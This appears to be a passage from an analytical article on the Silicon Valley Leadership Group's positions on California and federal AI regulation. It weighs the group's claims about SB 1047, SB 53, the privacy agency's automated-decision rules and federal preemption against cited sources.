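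Lofgren and Eshoo objected that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might shape the rules to protect their own position. Astral Codex Ten answers that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which would be odd if they expected to gain from it.

Thomas's version of the argument concerned companies working on medicine, disaster prevention and climate change. The bill's opening findings also cite potential advances from AI in "medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science".

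A hospital that merely used a covered model might have paid more or waited longer for it, and could have lost the service if the developer ordered a shutdown, although the developer would have had to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. The bill would also have voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability under it to such customers in return for access.

Climate researchers could have been directly subject to one requirement, the identity check on cloud customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. A very large climate simulation might have used that much, but few climate researchers have $100 million to spend on computing.

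The more likely harm was indirect. Researchers and small companies could have lost access to open models, which they can adapt cheaply on their own machines. Neither Thomas nor Encina Advisors tried to estimate that loss, and nobody could observe it because the bill was vetoed.

### Europe and CalCompute

The coalition also warned California against copying Europe. It wrote that some of the bill's mandates "exceed even those of the EU AI Act", the European Union's main law on AI, but didn't specify which mandates.

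The claim is probably right about some provisions. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act did not require annual outside audits of general-purpose models or identity checks on cloud customers, and SB 1047 required both. In most other respects the EU law was broader. It presumed that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations posed systemic risk and so needed extra precautions. That threshold was a tenth of SB 1047's and had no minimum training cost. The EU law also regulated uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which SB 1047 did not cover.

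The signatories blamed Europe's weaker technology sector on its regulations. The AI Act can't be evidence for this, because it had entered into force only that month.

The coalition's last complaint was that the bill did too little, because amendments had reduced CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for AI research, to "a mere feasibility study". That is close to the truth. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in June required the Department of Technology to create the cluster. The final text only called for a 14-member consortium to design a framework for one, and only if the legislature provided the money. Lofgren and Eshoo, who supported CalCompute, had also noticed that its funding was unclear.

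But this is a strange reason to ask for a veto, since a veto would also remove the framework. SB 53, the 2025 law on large AI developers, restored much the same arrangement, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

### Theoretical harms and shared aims

A month later, Thomas said SVLG shared the bill's aims. This is hard to reconcile with the coalition's view of the harms, because the bill's main aim was to prevent them, and that would make little sense if they could never happen.

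The two statements are consistent if "theoretical" meant only that the harms had not happened yet. SVLG could then have wanted to prevent them while thinking the law premature or badly designed. The statements are also consistent if Thomas was thinking of broader aims. The bill's findings mention realising the benefits of AI and giving academics and start-ups access to computing power, which hardly anyone in SVLG's position would oppose.

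SVLG may simply have accepted wording it would not have chosen, since eight organisations "from across the ideological spectrum" signed the letter. If so, Thomas's statement is the better guide to the group's own view. But he wrote it after the veto, when praising the bill's aims no longer risked helping it pass.

Other critics praised the goal too. In a letter opposing the bill, a16z (2024) called protecting Californians' security "a laudable goal". In a July letter, Anthropic called the bill's core aims "worthy" but declined to support it as written and proposed amendments. After legislators adopted many of them, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. SVLG is not known to have proposed a comparable list of amendments.

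## Positions on other state and federal AI rules

SVLG opposed SB 53, the law that succeeded SB 1047, even though Wiener, who wrote both bills, had left out most of what industry fought in 2024. The group's response to SB 53 is the best available test of Thomas's claim that it shared SB 1047's aims and only objected to the bill "as written".

### SB 53

SB 53 grew out of the expert group that Newsom convened when he vetoed SB 1047. When the group released an interim report in March 2025, Thomas thanked Newsom in *Statement from Ahmad Thomas, CEO of SVLG* for bringing the experts together and said industry and policymakers should develop "responsible AI frameworks". The final report came out in June, and Wiener used SB 53 to put its recommendations into law.

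In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and address catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models from theft and use outside evaluators. The bill doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework's contents, so a developer could in principle comply with a weak one, provided it was honest about it.

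| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, September 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute | Developers of models over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
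| Outside audits | Annual from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million |

Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller developers above the compute threshold only have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection.

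The developer of the hypothetical Model A, which cost $150 million to train, would have faced a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation of SB 1047. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 53 is broader in one respect, because it has no minimum training cost, so a second run of the same size would still be covered if computing became cheaper.

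SVLG seems to have joined the opposition only after Wiener added the transparency rules. An earlier version of the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and set out plans for the CalCompute cluster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition to it. By July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed SVLG and Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose letters SVLG had co-signed a year earlier, and a coalition of technology trade groups took the softer position of "oppose unless amended".

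Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet the opposition's concerns. They dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the bill covered. But they broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

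In September the committee still listed SVLG as an opponent and now listed Anthropic as a supporter. It warned that some organisations might not have had time to react to the latest amendments, which were less than a week old. But KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* still listed SVLG as an opponent of the bill when Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step".

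There is no known letter in which SVLG explains its opposition to SB 53. In the statement KQED quotes, Thomas promised to work with state leaders so that new laws "don't impose undue burdens on the most innovative companies in the world". He didn't say which parts of the bill he considered undue burdens. Several complaints in the 2024 letters no longer applied, including those about the price of computing and developers' liability for what users do. SVLG may have objected to the remaining compliance costs, or to California acting before Congress, but it hasn't said so.

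ICAP's director, not Thomas, came closest to giving an explanation, four months later. In *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*, Fan (2026) credited SB 53 with "much-needed legal clarity" but said it also introduced "a high-cost compliance ceiling", without estimating the cost. He worried that research needing a lot of computing power might move to less regulated places. Moving the computers might not help much, because SB 53 defines developers by the compute they use and the revenue they earn, wherever their data centres are.

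Fan also advised businesses to engage early, which he considered more effective than "last-minute opposition", and to help develop rules "rather than simply opposing regulation". This advice is somewhat at odds with SVLG's own position on SB 53.

There is little evidence about the law's effects since it came into force in January 2026. The Office of Emergency Services' first summary of reported incidents and the Attorney General's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until 1 January 2027. Fan reports that Bay Area AI companies raised $122 billion in 2025, but that was before the law took effect.

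Even good data on SB 53 would be a weak test of the warnings about SB 1047. Large developers were already writing safety frameworks, so a law that mostly requires them to publish and follow one should be fairly cheap to obey. The data wouldn't show how they would have reacted to mandatory audits, a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, or much larger fines. If SB 53 did drive companies away, though, that would suggest stricter laws would too.

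### Automated decisions

Thomas made his most detailed argument against an AI rule in *Rethinking California's flawed AI regulations*, a 2025 opinion article in Capitol Weekly. He criticized the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft rules on "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that uses personal information to make decisions about people, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. The same package required cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments.

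He warned of $3.5 billion in costs and a potential loss of 98,000 jobs "in the first year alone". The cost figure is accurate and comes from the agency's own economic assessment, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024), prepared by Behnke, Chang and colleagues. The jobs figure is at least plausible, since *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (CalChamber Alert, 2024) reports that the assessment projected job losses peaking at 126,000 in 2030.

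But most of the $3.5 billion had little to do with AI. A critique published by the state's business lobby, CalChamber (2024), breaks it down:

| Part of the package | First-year cost | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.1 billion | 60% |
| Automated decisions | $0.8 billion | 23% |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $0.4 billion | 11% |
| Risk assessments | $0.2 billion | 6% |

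Thomas also quoted the most expensive year. Over the first ten years, the assessment put average costs at $1.08 billion a year.

He left out the projected benefits. In a summary of the assessment, the California Department of Finance (2024) put the direct benefits to businesses at $1.5 billion in 2027 and almost $19 billion a year on average over a decade, about 17 times the average cost. By the agency's estimates, the rules would cost businesses more than they saved in the first year, but the later savings would be many times the cost.

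There are good reasons to doubt those numbers. The only benefit the agency could quantify was a reduction in cybercrime, and it expected the savings to reach $66.3 billion by 2036, according to *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI*, a legal blog post. The savings would have to grow by about 52 per cent a year for nine years to reach that figure from $1.5 billion in 2027. According to the critique that CalChamber publicised, the agency had overstated the savings and understated the costs.

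Thomas could have made a stronger case from the same assessment. It attributed $0.8 billion of first-year costs to the automated-decision rules, the part he mainly objected to, but the benefit it quantified came from a different part of the package. The agency couldn't reliably quantify the benefits to consumers, so he had good reason to call them "uncertain".

His example of a small company is less convincing. He wrote that a start-up with 20 employees would face nearly the same audit requirements as a company with thousands. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the final rules require an audit if a business earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Other businesses need one only if they have more than $25 million in revenue and handle either the personal information of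 at least 250,000 consumers or the sensitive information of at least 50,000. A 20-person data broker could need an audit, but most start-ups of that size wouldn't.

Thomas acknowledged that the agency had begun to reconsider parts of the draft. It narrowed the rules considerably in May 2025, and its board approved them unanimously on 24 July. Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* notes that the agency removed references to AI and to behavioural advertising. Removing the references to behavioural advertising partly addressed Thomas's worry about small shops that find customers online.

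He had also warned that the rules would give people a right to opt out of fraud detection and identity checks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* explains that the final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. A fraud tool that flags a payment for an employee to examine would probably not be covered, but one that automatically refuses a customer might be.

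The changes roughly halved the agency's estimate of ten-year costs, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the agency still expected the benefits to be much larger. Many others, including Newsom, had pressed for changes, so it is hard to know whether Thomas's article made any difference.

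California's Office of Administrative Law approved the package on 23 September 2025 (Skadden, *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations*, 2025), and parts of it took effect in January 2026. Businesses don't have to comply with the automated-decision rules until 1 January 2027 (Privacy World, *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty*, 2025), so Thomas's predictions about them are still untested.

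### Competition law and what SVLG supports

In March 2026, Thomas urged legislators to halt SB 1074, a competition bill by Wiener (*Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on SB 1074*). The bill would have stopped online platforms owned by companies worth at least $1 trillion from favouring their own products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). It stalled in April on a 3–3 committee vote, according to Axios' *California antitrust bill to rein in Big Tech stalls* (2026).

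In its *2025 Select Member Snapshot* (2026), SVLG tells members that it advanced "supportive legislation" on AI and blocked measures that threatened innovation, but it doesn't name a bill in either category. SVLG's clearest support is for deployment. Its *Technology & Innovation* describes years of work with state regulators on driverless cars, including successful lobbying for commercial services.

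The group says it wants some rules. At a briefing in October 2025, less than three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, it called for a balance between removing "overly restrictive regulations" and adding "smart, responsible guardrails", according to its *SVLG Hosts 2025 Legislative Recap and 2026 Preview*. It gave no example of either. In May 2026 its members met lawmakers and officials at Microsoft's offices in Sacramento and complained about pending proposals that could "stifle innovation". The group's account of the meeting, *SVLG Convenes Annual Advocacy Day to Shape California's Competitiveness*, does not name the proposals. SVLG is not known to have backed a bill that would put new safety duties on AI developers.

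### The Biden order and the Trump plan

Thomas has been warmer towards federal AI policy, and has praised presidents of both parties. When President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, Thomas said in *Statement of SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on White House Executive Order* that it took "meaningful steps" towards responsible AI. He singled out its plans for standards, tools and tests to make AI systems safe and trustworthy.

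The order required developers of models above the 10^26 threshold, which SB 1047 later borrowed, to report their training runs and safety test results to the federal government. Thomas didn't object to the threshold or the reporting. SB 53 requires similar disclosure, so his objection to it can't simply be that governments should never ask developers about safety. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it.

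In a 2023 statement, Thomas called federal action "vital" and then predicted that Sacramento and other state capitols would be "ground zero" for further AI policy. He presented the states' role as a reason for the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG) to take part in state policymaking, without complaining about it. He might prefer AI rules to come from Washington, but he didn't quite say so in the statement. In an article from around the same time, SVLG predicted that the federal government would look to California when it wrote its own rules.

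President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and published his AI Action Plan that July. In *Silicon Valley Leadership Group CEO Ahmad Thomas Statement*, Thomas commended the administration for investing in infrastructure, speeding up permits for data centres and supporting workforce training. He was also proud that Silicon Valley business leaders had helped shape the plan's principles.

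The plan also recommended that the federal government withhold AI funding from states with burdensome AI regulations, but leave states free to pass prudent laws that didn't unduly restrict innovation. Thomas mentioned neither recommendation, so his praise for the plan as a whole is poor evidence that he supported using federal money to discourage state regulation. He ended by promising to work with "federal, state, and local partners".

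### Preemption

Since 2025, Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI, or at least from enforcing many of their AI rules. Thomas and SVLG have no known position on any of these attempts.

The first was a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI rules, which Republicans attached to a budget bill in 2025. On 9 June, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and many other business groups told Senate leaders that they strongly supported it. The signatories included the San Jose Chamber of Commerce and the Bay Area Council, which had signed the August 2024 coalition letter alongside SVLG. SVLG didn't sign the 2025 letter, but this doesn't show that it opposed the moratorium, since most of the signatories were chambers of commerce and SVLG may never have seen the letter.

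SVLG was following the debate. The notice for an online briefing on 30 June, Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *Capitol-to-Capitol Lunch Brief* (2025), listed the moratorium as a topic. Thomas helped open the event, and two Washington lobbyists discussed the chances of a unified federal approach. The Senate had voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The group's account of the event, Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *SVLG Hosts Capitol to Capitol Lunch Brief on AI Policy*, reports the removal as breaking news, without expressing relief or regret.

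Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but failed again. Matsui (2025), a Democratic member of Congress from Sacramento, opposed the attempt and called it a revival of "the same flawed policy". On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws (DLA Piper, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025). The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, and it threatened to cut states' funding.

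An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected the order to have limited practical effect in the short and medium term, and advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. Two later proposals, a 2026 White House framework and a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, could displace a law such as SB 53 only if Congress acted.

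SVLG's only known comment on the December order is in Fan's brief, which is mostly descriptive. He called preemption "uncertain but increasingly contested" and wrote that until Congress or the courts settled it, California's choices would still count and might become templates for other states. None of the ten items on an SVLG news list covering 2025 to May 2026 concerns preemption.

Thomas has not declared a position on whether federal law should preempt state AI rules. The closest SVLG came to one was in a September 2024 letter organised by the California Chamber of Commerce, in which the group and its co-signatories said they preferred federal rules to a Californian law. That preference does not show that they wanted Congress to cancel state rules, particularly when, as with the 2025 moratorium, no federal law was ready to replace them.
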